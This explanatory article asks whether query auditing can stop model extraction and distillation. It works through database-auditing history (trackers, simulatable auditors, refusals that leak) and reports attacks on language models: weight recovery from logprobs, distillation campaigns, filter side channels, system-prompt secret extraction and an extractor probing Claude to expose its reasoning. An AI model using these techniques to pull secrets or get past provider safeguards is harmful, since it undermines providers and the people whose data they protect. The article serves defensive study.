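# Can auditing query streams stop model extraction and distillation?

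## What can be copied through an API, and what is query auditing?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable AI models without giving customers the models themselves. A customer's program sends queries to a model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Someone who collects enough answers can sometimes work out part of the model's internal structure, train another model to do the same work, or recover text from the model's training data. An extractor is anyone who sends queries for one of these purposes.

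Providers look for extractors by monitoring the query stream, the sequence of queries they receive from one or many accounts. In the 1970s, database researchers took up a similar problem, which came to be called query auditing. They wanted to know when a database that answers statistical questions must refuse one because the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a secret. It is unclear how far their results apply to language models, which answer almost any question in free text.

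### What passes through an API

A query to a language model is mainly a prompt. Customers can send text, images or files, as OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes, and get back text or structured data that another program can read. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return some of these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer and of a few of the most likely alternatives.

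Such figures help a customer judge how strongly the model favored a word. They also give an extractor more information than the text does. If a model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris", for example, the probabilities show how likely the other candidate tokens were, which the text does not.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can be much longer than the answer. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The customer pays for all of these tokens, but OpenAI withholds the trace and offers an optional summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model, a second model writes the summary, and the newest models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. Google also offers summaries of the "raw thoughts" of its Gemini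 models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace, but the later Claude 4 models returned only a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells access to Claude. Most models and providers still make reasoning tokens available, according to *Reasoning Tokens*, the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a September 2026 report, that it is cautious because a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

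### Parameters, skills and training data

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or closely reproducing its input-output behaviour, from its answers. The parameters are the numbers that training sets, and together they determine how the model responds to any input. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 each. In their notation, a model's output on a prompt *p* is softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*)), where *g*(*p*) is a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state, the matrix **W** turns that list into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The last layer is **W**, which the team recovered up to a transformation that the answers leave undetermined.

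From this, Carlini and colleagues also learned that the internal list has 1,024 numbers for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had not published. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the list and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. They had OpenAI's approval for the work on its models, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards. The layer is a small part of a model, so it was not enough to run a copy of ada. The result mattered because earlier methods for recovering parameters had not worked on commercial language models.

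A copy can also behave like the original without sharing its parameters. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. The researchers trained versions of BERT, an openly available language model, to mimic commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, using outputs from the companies' paid APIs. How closely a copy must match the original depends on its purpose. The goal is called *fidelity* when the copy should give nearly the same output as the original on every valid input, and *accuracy* when it only has to perform as well in a particular domain.

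Most competitors want a skill, so they would settle for less than fidelity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, the Chinese company MiniMax exchanged over 13 million queries and answers with Claude to improve its own model at agentic coding (writing software over many steps with little human help) and at using software tools. A company with this aim does not need Claude's last layer or a model that words things the way Claude does.

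The third target is the training data. Models memorise some of their training text, and training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book each would reproduce in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking. They are also not typical, since the team tried eleven books still in copyright and most experiments yielded 10% or less. Extracting a novel may harm the novelist and leave the provider to answer for it in court, whereas copying a coding skill harms the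 provider.

### Distillation and why providers restrict it

The usual way to copy a skill is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to give similar ones. If the training goes well, the student also responds to new prompts much as the teacher would. The imitation of the embedding models was also distillation. The terms overlap because distillation is a method that can produce the result called model extraction.

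A teacher can help train a student without supplying answers for it to repeat. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and such grades can steer a student's training. Reasoning traces seem to be especially good training material. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment in which OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks. Students given the exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, which suggests that summaries leave out information valuable to a copier.

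Distillation is legitimate in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and sell those to customers. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse Chinese companies of abusing distillation, but in a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026 they also call it a legitimate and useful technique. They object to large-scale copying of restricted capabilities in breach of the providers' terms of use.

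Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, forbid customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing AI models, unless Anthropic has expressly approved it. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same restriction.

The company gives a commercial reason and a safety reason for objecting. A competitor that distils Claude acquires capabilities much faster and more cheaply than by developing them itself. The copy is also unlikely to keep the safeguards that Anthropic builds to stop people from using its models to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The commercial reason would apply to any business whose product costs much less to imitate than to develop. The safety reason depends more on what the copier does next, since a company that distils a model can add its own safeguards.

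Providers use separate terms for the kind of distillation they forbid. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses "distillation attacks" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, while OpenAI defines "adversarial distillation" as systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help build or improve another model. Secrecy, scale and lack of permission describe the asker or many queries taken together, so a request to fix a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from a programmer or from a company collecting training data.

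### Auditing a payroll database

Databases have a simple version of this difficulty. Suppose a company's payroll database gives managers totals but never an individual's salary. A manager asks for the total pay of the six people in the design department and gets $432,000. The manager then asks for the total pay of the designers who have been with the company for more than a year, and gets $360,000 for five people. The sixth designer, who joined in the spring, therefore earns $72,000. The database is meant to answer both kinds of question, and a ban on questions about fewer than five people would have allowed both.

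InformIT's textbook chapter *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* gives a similar example with student records. A user who knows that Baker is a woman studying electrical engineering asks how many such students there are and learns that there is one. The user then asks for the sum of grade points in that group and gets Baker's own figure, 2.5. Such unique combinations are rarer in a large database, but a user who knows of a recent change, such as a new employee, has another way to learn one person's data.

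Ordinary access control decides who may see which data. As Lu, Li and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, it cannot prevent this kind of disclosure, because the user only combines answers that the system allowed them to see. An auditor has to examine the combination. In *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, Shmatikov reduces this task to asking whether the answer to the new query, combined with the answers to all the earlier ones, reveals something.

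An auditor can ask this before or after the database answers. *Offline* auditing detects leaks by checking whether queries that have already been answered gave away anything forbidden. In the payroll case, this comes too late to protect the sixth designer, although the company can still discipline the manager or close the account. *Online* auditing is meant to prevent leaks by deciding whether to answer each query as it arrives. The manager would get the first total but be refused the second.

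Prevention is harder than detection because the auditor has to decide at once, without knowing what the user will ask next. If it wrongly refuses a query, a manager with an honest reason for wanting the second total doesn't get it. An offline auditor can wait for more queries and bring in other evidence. Detection is also more useful for protecting a language model than for protecting a payroll. A single subtraction exposes a salary completely, whereas copying a skill may take a great many answers, so a provider that notices halfway can withhold the rest. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

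### What an auditor needs

Any auditor, online or offline, needs four things: a definition of the secret, a record of what earlier answers have revealed, a rule for refusing, and knowledge of which queries come from the same party. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) includes specific versions of the first three. They correspond to a "forbidden view" (the part of the database that should have stayed confidential), a batch of queries that the database has answered, and a definition of what makes the batch suspicious. The sections that follow test each of the four requirements against language models.

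The secret in the payroll database is easy to define because each salary is a number in a known place. A model's parameters are also numbers, but its skill at coding is not stored in any one record, and the provider sells customers access to that skill.

Query auditing requires tracking what the answers reveal together, which takes more than logging them. For example, if two payroll totals differ by one employee, subtracting one from the other reveals that person's salary. A model provider can log every prompt and answer and still have no comparable way to calculate how much of a skill they have conveyed.

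The rule for refusing queries then has to separate safe queries from unsafe ones. Database researchers worked out exactly how to do this for totals, maxima and some other simple statistics. A provider has to apply its rule to requests that paying customers also make, and each time it wrongly refuses a safe request, it turns a customer away.

Knowledge of who is asking is the easiest of the four to take for granted. If one manager asks for the total pay of all six designers and a colleague asks for the total for five of them, an auditor that keeps a separate record for each manager sees two harmless questions. Together, the managers can subtract one answer from the other to get the sixth designer's pay. Anthropic gives an example from its own traffic, a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business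 might send that prompt, but Anthropic recognised it as part of a campaign because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Even a provider that links all its own accounts may hold only part of the record, because the companies behind such campaigns spread their requests over several providers and platforms, according to NSA, CISA and FBI.

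## How does an auditor decide which database queries are safe to answer?

The simplest way to protect individual records in a statistical database is to refuse queries about groups that are too small. Researchers soon found ways around this rule, and the rules that replaced it depend on more of the user's earlier queries.

### Minimum query sizes

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), illustrate the problem with an invented university college that has 12 employees. A user wants to know the salary of Dodd, its only female computer science professor. If the system requires at least two records per query, it will not total the pay of female computer science professors. But it will give the total for all 12 employees, $194,000, and the total for everyone except female computer science professors, $179,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. To prevent this, the system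 must also refuse queries that leave out too few people. With *n* records and a minimum of *k*, it answers only if the group has between *k* and *n* − *k* members.

The user can get around this limit too. The college's five women earn $90,000 between them, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so subtracting again gives Dodd's salary, $15,000. Both groups are large enough for the system to answer. The four women form a *tracker*, a group of permitted size that helps a user calculate a figure the system refuses to give. Schlörer had already described trackers of this kind. They take some work, because the user needs a new one for each person and has to know enough about that person to construct it.

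Denning and her co-authors showed that a single tracker can serve for everyone in the database. Any group *T* will do if it has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. Write q(*G*) for the total of a group *G*, and *Q* for the total of the whole database, which the user gets by adding the total for *T* to the total for everyone outside *T*. If a group *C* is too small to ask about, then

q(*C*) = q(*C* or *T*) + q(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*.

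The two queries on the right count everybody once and the members of *C* a second time, so subtracting *Q* leaves only *C*. In the college, the men can serve as *T*. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, who already include Dodd, earn $90,000. Subtracting $194,000 from the sum gives Dodd's salary, $15,000. The same tracker works for any other employee.

A general tracker always exists if the database has at least 4*k* records and its categories distinguish at least 2*k* + 1 kinds of people. When the minimum, *k*, is two, eight records and five kinds of people are enough. Most real databases are far more varied. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records. Denning and colleagues point out that this variety also makes a database worth studying.

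Raising the minimum group size *k* does not solve the problem. Once *k* exceeds a quarter of the records, no single group can serve as a general tracker, but a pair of groups can serve the same purpose until *k* exceeds a third. By then the system answers queries for only about a third of the possible group sizes, which makes it of little use to honest researchers. Even then, trackers for particular people usually still exist.

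### Limits on overlap

The subtraction that exposes Dodd works because the two groups of women have four members in common. A second rule therefore compares each new query with the user's earlier ones and refuses it if it shares too many records with any of them. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. In their model every query asks for the total of exactly *k* records, so *k* is now a fixed size and not a minimum. No two queries may share more than *r* records, and the user already knows *l* of the *n* values in the database. They wrote S(*n*, *k*, *r*, *l*) for the smallest number of queries that lets the user work out one more value, and proved that

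S(*n*, *k*, *r*, *l*) ≥ 1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1)) / *r*.

The proof counts the values that must cancel. To isolate one value, the user must cancel every other unknown value in the first query, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query contains *k* records. The target and the *l* known values do not need to cancel, which leaves *k* − (*l* + 1) that do. Each further query can repeat at most *r* of them.

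If each query covers ten records, no two queries may share more than one record, and the user knows nothing in advance, the lower bound is ten queries. Dobkin and his co-authors also gave a method that needs 19 queries, provided the database has at least 91 records. The method can be pictured by placing 90 of the records in a grid of nine rows and ten columns. The user asks for the total of each row, and then for the total of each column together with the 91st record. No two of these queries share more than one record. The column queries add up to the whole grid plus ten times the 91st record, so subtracting the row totals and dividing by ten gives that record's value. With fewer than 55 records, however, no sequence of permitted queries reveals any record's value.

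Nineteen queries are not many, and Adam and Wortmann (1989) concluded in their survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, that the bound was no practical obstacle in typical settings. The rule also interferes with ordinary research. A hospital could not publish one figure for all its patients and another for those receiving a particular treatment, because the second group is contained in the first.

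Counting shared records is also only a rough test of whether answers leak individual records. Dobkin and colleagues give an example with nine political donors, where a user can ask only for the total given by donors who share an industry, political leaning, region or degree of favour from the administration. There are twelve such totals, each covering three donors. No two totals have more than two donors in common, so a limit of two shared records would allow all twelve queries, even though the answers together reveal what every donor gave.

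### Exact auditing of totals

An auditor can calculate what the answers reveal in combination. *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) describes a method for queries that ask for totals. The auditor writes each answered query as a row with one column per record, entering 1 if the total includes that record and 0 if it doesn't. Users can multiply the answers by constants and add or subtract the results, and the auditor can do the same with the rows. If some combination of rows has zeros in every column except one, a user can calculate the value of that column's record.

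Suppose four employees earn x1, x2, x3 and x4. The database has answered queries A and B below, and the user now requests C.

| Query | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 + x2 + x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $180,000 |
| B: x1 + x2 + x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $190,000 |
| C: x3 + x4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $150,000 |
| A − B + C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | $140,000 |

From A and B alone, the user learns that the fourth employee earns $10,000 more than the third, but neither salary. Answering C would reveal both, because A minus B plus C equals 2·x3, so the third employee earns $70,000 and the fourth earns $80,000. The auditor therefore has to refuse C. A minimum query size of two records would have allowed C, and a limit of one shared record between queries would have blocked B, which was harmless at the time.

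The auditor decides this without using the salaries, since the rows depend only on which people each total covers. The order of the queries affects which ones it refuses. If the user had asked for A and C first, the auditor would have answered both and refused B. An auditor that had all the queries in advance could try to choose its refusals to release as much harmless information as possible. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that making the best choice is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems with no known method that is fast in every case.

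Checking one query at a time is much easier. A query whose row is a combination of earlier rows gives the user no new information, so the auditor can answer it and need not store it. The stored rows therefore never outnumber the records. In the worst case, the time to check a new query grows with the square of the number of records, so a million records could require on the order of a trillion steps per query. Adam and Wortmann considered the method suitable only for small databases. They also describe later work by Chin and others on narrower queries, where the records are in a fixed order and each total covers an unbroken stretch of them, such as everyone aged 30 to 40. The time to check these queries grows only in proportion to the number of records, as long as there are fewer queries than records.

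According to Shieh and Lin's *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (1999), Chin's scheme also prohibits updates to the data, because the time and storage would otherwise grow without limit. If the third employee gets a raise, for example, the new salary is another unknown, so the auditor has to add a column for it. The auditor also has to keep the old column, because the old salary remains confidential and still appears in earlier answers.

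Even when the data does not change, the method protects only exact values. Suppose two employees together earn $61,000 and the company pays nobody less than $30,000. Each must earn between $30,000 and $31,000, yet the auditor would allow a query for their total because it does not isolate either salary. The method is also stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes that users know exactly which people each total covers. Adam and Wortmann, citing Denning, doubt that many users do.

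### When exact auditing becomes too slow

The row method treats every secret as a number that could take any value. Many confidential facts are yes or no, which lets the user deduce more from the answers. Shmatikov gives an example with four values, w, x, y and z, which could record whether each of four patients has an illness (1) or not (0). The database has answered that x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. The last two answers imply that x and y are equal. They cannot both be 1, because x + y + w would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, and w and z are 1. The row method would have allowed all three queries, because fractions also fit the answers. For example, x, y and z could each be one half and w could be 0.

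An exact auditor for yes-or-no data therefore has to consider which combinations of 0s and 1s fit the answers. A patient's status is still secret if two combinations fit the answers but differ on that patient, so the auditor only needs to find one such pair. To show that the status has leaked, it has to rule out every combination in which the patient has the opposite status, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional patient. In the early 2000s, Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that this auditing problem is coNP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

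Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, give a short proof of the same result. It uses only queries that count how many of three patients are ill, and the answer is always 1. Deciding whether any set of ill patients fits a list of such answers is a known NP-complete problem, and anyone with a fast auditor could use it to solve that problem quickly. Jonsson and Krokhin also identified which kinds of query an auditor can check quickly when the secret has a limited number of possible values. They showed that checking all other kinds is coNP-complete, assuming a conjecture that was open at the time.

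The type of statistic also matters. Maxima of ordinary numbers are easy to audit if users can ask only for maxima. In an example from Shmatikov's lecture, the larger of x1 and x2 is 9, and the larger of x1 and x3 is 4. Since x1 is at most 4, x2 must be 9. Either x1 or x3 must be 4, but the user can't tell which. The auditor can find such leaks by noting the lowest maximum that applies to each record and checking whether any answer is the lowest for only one record.

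Chin proved in 1986 that auditing becomes hard again when users can mix totals with maxima. Each total gives the auditor an equation, while a maximum means that at least one record in the group has the stated value, without showing which one. The auditor may therefore have to check each possibility against all the equations, and every further maximum multiplies the number of cases.

These results concern the worst case, which an auditor may never face. A small database, or one that accepts only simple queries, can still be practical to audit exactly. When the calculation takes too long, the auditor can refuse to answer, which protects the data but blocks some harmless queries. It can also use a faster, deliberately cautious test. Kleinberg and his co-authors proposed one for yes-or-no data. No patient's status leaks if each patient has a counterpart with the opposite status who appears in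 exactly the same queries, because swapping the two would leave all the answers unchanged. This test also refuses some safe queries, and because it depends on the true values, its refusals can reveal information.

The difficulty of auditing does not protect the secret either. An auditor's method must handle any queries that arrive, but a user can learn the secret from a single case that happens to be easy, such as the four-patient example, which anyone can solve with pencil and paper.

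An approach that needs less computation is to look for users who seem to be trying to expose individual records. Adam and Wortmann describe a 1983 proposal by McLeish, who calculated how specific a user's queries would typically be if they were well suited to this. The system would log each user's queries and treat a close match to that level of specificity as a sign of an attempt. The work was preliminary and did not address running time or storage. Because the test is based on a guess about the user's intent, it can flag an honest researcher and miss a leak that the row method would catch.

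### Users who pool their answers

Overlap limits and the row method both depend on the auditor knowing what the user has already learned. Two users who each stay within the rules can still pool their answers, like the two managers who asked about the designers' pay.

The auditor could keep one set of rows for everybody. This stops people from pooling their answers, but it severely limits how many queries the auditor can answer. If a database has given out as many independent totals as it has records, anyone who holds all the answers can solve for every value. The auditor of a payroll with 1,000 employees can therefore never answer more than 999 independent totals, and all users share that allowance for as long as the data stay the same. Once they have used it up, the auditor can answer only queries whose answers already follow from earlier ones. In practice the refusals begin sooner, because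 some combinations of totals would reveal a salary long before the limit is reached. A user with no interest in anyone's salary can also use up answers that somebody else needs.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed something in between as part of a larger design for secure databases. The system would keep a profile for each group of users, recording what the group had learned from earlier queries and what it knew from elsewhere. Adam and Wortmann knew of no complete working version in 1989. Even a working version would have needed somebody to decide who belonged to which group, and a company can't know which employees share what they learn from their queries, though it may know which ones work together.

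Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing was practical for real databases, partly because an auditor could not feasibly account for collusion, although they thought it too early to abandon the idea. Miklau and Suciu, in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, later proposed a precise standard for deciding whether published data reveal anything about a confidential query, even when several parties combine what they have received. Such an analysis helps an owner who knows what each party holds and which of them might cooperate.

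Another option is a rule that protects the records equally no matter who asks. The database's owner divides the records into fixed groups of at least two people, and the system releases figures only for whole groups or combinations of them. No matter how many users cooperate, they can't work out anything more detailed than the total for each group. The auditor doesn't need a record of past queries, but it has to hold back changes to a group until at least two people have joined or left. Otherwise, comparing the old and new totals would reveal the data of the one person who joined or left.

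With fixed groups, nobody can ask about a set of people that cuts across them. Schlörer examined many real databases and found that a considerable number of the natural groups contained only one person, and that merging these with larger groups lost a lot of information. In databases with many nearly empty categories, the loss could exceed half. Denning and colleagues had already concluded that a database cannot keep individual records completely secret and also give exact statistics for any group a user chooses. A database can protect records by limiting users to fixed groups or by adding noise that makes its answers inexact.

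## How can a refusal reveal what it protects?

The auditors described so far protect a secret by refusing any query whose answer would expose it. This works only if the user learns nothing from the refusal itself. In *Denials leak information* (2013), the journal version of a 2005 paper, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that many auditors fail this condition and described a kind that meets it.

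### A refused maximum

Suppose a database holds three different numbers, x1, x2 and x3. Users may ask for the largest number in a group, and the auditor must stop them from learning any individual number. A user asks for the maximum of all three and learns that it is 9. The user then asks for the maximum of x1 and x2.

If the true answer is 9, the auditor can give it, because the user learns only that either x1 or x2 is 9, not which. If the true answer is lower, say 7, the auditor has to refuse, because the answer would reveal that x3 is 9. An auditor that checks the true answer before deciding therefore refuses only when x3 is 9, and a user who knows how the auditor works can infer this from the refusal.

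This is leakage by refusal, and it can affect many records. In a company with 900 employees who all earn different amounts, a user could divide the staff into 300 groups of three and ask the same two questions about each group. If the groups are random, the third person is the best paid in about 100 of them, and the refusal in each of those groups reveals that person's exact salary.

Shmatikov gives two more examples, which he credits to Nissim. In one, the auditor has already disclosed that three numbers add up to 15, then refuses to give their maximum. The maximum would expose a number only if all three were 5, so the refusal reveals all of them.

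In the other example, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within one unit. A user asks for x1 + x2, and the auditor refuses. Only an extreme total would reveal that much, so both numbers must be near 0 or both near 100. The user then asks for x2 + x3 and gets 50. Since x2 can't be near 100, x1 and x2 must lie between 0 and 1, and x3 between 49 and 50. The auditor therefore has to keep a record of its refusals as well as its answers, because the total of 50 would seem harmless if it checked only the answers.

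The cautious test that Kleinberg and his co-authors proposed for yes-or-no data has the same weakness. If a user first asks how many of two patients are ill, the test allows the query only if exactly one is. A refusal therefore reveals that either both patients are ill or neither is.

### Refusals that a user could predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is a *simulatable* auditor, which decides whether to refuse a query without looking at the true answer. It uses only the new query, the earlier queries and their answers, all of which the user also has. Formally, there must be a procedure, called the simulator, that reaches the same decision as the auditor from these inputs, without access to the data. The user could run the simulator before asking and know whether the auditor would refuse, so the refusal adds no information.

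In the example with the maximum of 9, a simulatable auditor considers every answer still possible for the second query. One of these, 7, would reveal x3, so the auditor refuses whatever the true numbers are. The user therefore can't conclude anything from the refusal.

The answers so far leave the user with a list of possible databases. If an auditor checks the true answer to decide whether to refuse, a refusal lets the user cross out every database for which it would have answered. A simulatable auditor makes the same decision for every database on the list, so the user can't cross out any.

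Kenthapadi and colleagues showed how to build such an auditor for maxima. What a new maximum reveals depends only on how it ranks among the maxima already given, so instead of testing every possible number, the auditor can test each earlier maximum, one number from each gap between them, one above them all and one below them all. After ten different answers, it has at most 21 numbers to test.

The simulatable auditor refuses harmless queries more often. If the three numbers are in random order, x3 is the largest only one time in three. The other two times, the auditor refuses a query it could safely have answered. Once it has disclosed that three numbers total 15, it can never disclose their maximum, because the maximum might be 5, which would reveal that all three numbers are 5.

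Yes-or-no data leads to the most refusals. If a user asks how many of 500 patients are ill, the answer could be 0 or 500, and either would reveal every patient's status. An auditor that has to exclude every such possibility must refuse the first query, and then every later one for the same reason. Totals of ordinary numbers avoid the problem because the row method doesn't use the salaries, so it is already simulatable.

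A refusal can reveal some information without harming privacy. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor that works out what its refusals reveal and accounts for this in later decisions. It is designed for a mixture of totals, maxima, minima and deviations. It can answer some queries that a simulatable auditor would refuse, but it needs more computation, and such mixtures are already hard to audit.

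### Protecting approximate values

The row method would still allow the total of $61,000 that narrows two employees' salaries to a range of $1,000. Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed a second definition of compromise that covers such cases. It assumes that the user already knows how salaries are distributed in general. The auditor divides the range of possible salaries into equal intervals and compares the probability that a person's salary lies in each interval before and after the answers. The answers are safe if, for every person *i* and every interval *I*,

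1 − λ ≤ Pr(x*i* in *I*, given the answers) / Pr(x*i* in *I*) ≤ 1 / (1 − λ).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the probabilities may change. Suppose salaries from $30,000 to $130,000 are all equally likely and are divided into ten intervals of $10,000, so each interval starts with a probability of 10%. If λ is 0.5, each probability must stay between 5% and 20%. A total of $61,000 for two people fails, because both salaries must then be in the lowest interval. A total of $160,000 passes, because it leaves every probability at 10%.

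A total's safety now depends on its size, which a simulatable auditor may not check. Instead, the auditor generates many random databases that fit the earlier answers, calculates the new total in each, and refuses the query if too many of those totals would be unsafe. In the example, most totals for two people would rule out at least one interval, so the auditor would refuse the query even when the true total was a harmless $160,000. Totals for large groups are easier to release because they usually reveal little about any one member.

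An auditor that works from samples will sometimes give an unsafe answer. The definition allows this as long as, for any strategy that uses at most *T* queries, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe set of answers is at most δ, a small number that the database's owner chooses. The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution. If the user knows more about someone than the auditor assumes, an answer that passed the test may still reveal that person's salary.

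### Filters that check the secret

Companies that offer language models don't usually calculate what a set of answers reveals, but some have used filters that behave like the auditor with the maximum of 9. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied such components in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They define a side channel as a part of the system around a model that leaks more about the training data, or about other users' queries, than the model would by itself.

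One such component is a filter that blocks any output matching the training data. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered one as an option. If the filter is strict, any output it lets through was not in the training data, and a blocked output can confirm a guess about what was. Debenedetti and colleagues tested Copilot with code added to a popular project at different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the sampled code from after October 2021, so the team inferred that its training data ended then.

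They also simulated a more serious leak by adding a filter to GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models. The filter's list of forbidden text included 1,000 private cryptographic keys, as though the keys had been in the training data. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average. GPT-Neo had not memorised the keys, so the leak came from the filter.

This filter is not simulatable, because its decisions depend on training data that the user can't see. A filter that blocked everything in the format of a private key would reveal nothing about which keys it was protecting, but it would also block the dummy keys that programmers put in tests and documentation. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the model, does not prevent the first filter's leak,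 because that filter checks the record directly.

A filter can also fail by letting too much through. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that reliably blocked exact copies of training text, but the models still produced close copies with different spelling, punctuation or synonyms. In the worst case, counting close copies doubled the measured share of test passages that a model had memorised. Copilot's filter likewise blocked a famous function from the video game *Quake* in one form but let it through in another.

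Debenedetti and colleagues also studied filters that compare each query with everyone's earlier queries, so that an attacker can't escape notice by using several accounts. One design rejected any image that closely resembled an earlier one. Posing as ordinary users, the researchers submitted 1,000 images and kept another 1,000 back. They could then identify the submitted images from the rejections without error. None of the model extraction detectors that they reviewed combined queries across users at the time, but they warned that any that did would have a similar leak.

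The same problem affects the shared record that would stop two managers from pooling payroll totals. Only someone who knows all the earlier queries can predict a simulatable auditor's refusals. If the auditor refuses one manager because of a colleague's query, the manager learns that somebody has asked a related question, though not what anyone earns. When a model provider links accounts, extractors become easier to find, but each refusal also comes to depend on other customers' activity.

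### Secrets in a model's context

Copilot's early versions and GPT-Neo are old systems, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns secrets in a model's context, the text available to the model when it answers. This text often includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the application's developer. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. They obtained the code from 296 of them. They also found behaviour in Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-pro that could let a user check guesses about the code against the model's refusals.

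A model sometimes reveals a secret by quoting it in the refusal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which a user tried to obtain a protected value already in the model's context. The model leaked the value in 52 trials, and in 27 of those it quoted the value while declining to provide it. Three of the nine configurations tested never leaked, so better models or settings can prevent this mistake.

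A model that correctly refuses to reveal a secret still gives away some information about it in harmless answers to other questions, according to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). In the paper's experiments, an AI system trained to exploit this recovered full Social Security numbers from assistants built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a similar result with four-digit PINs and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Even after a filter removed every output containing the PIN or anything close to it, about 20 outputs were enough to identify 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities each.

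Telling a model to try harder to hide a secret can create a new clue. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. A second model then tried to pick the secret from two options based on the story, and it was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the instruction to hide the word was stronger, the models avoided its subject so thoroughly that the guesser did worse than chance. Anyone who notices this pattern can do better than chance by choosing the opposite answer.

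Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret word, because the models tended to tell one of a few stock jokes whatever the word was. A simulatable auditor's refusals protect the data for the same reason, since they do not depend on the secret. A model with a secret in its context can seldom keep everything it writes independent of that secret. Serpa and her co-authors recommend keeping secrets out of system prompts and enforcing important rules with separate software. A hidden reasoning trace is harder to keep out of the context, because the model needs it to write its answer. These experiments used codes, words and numbers as secrets, so they do not show how much an ordinary answer reveals about the reasoning behind it.

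### The twelve-thousand-request test

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an extractor that learned from refusals on a large scale. The extractor, an AI company that Anthropic does not name in this case, sent Claude over 12,000 test requests to find out which techniques would make it reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the extractor used those techniques in a larger distillation campaign.

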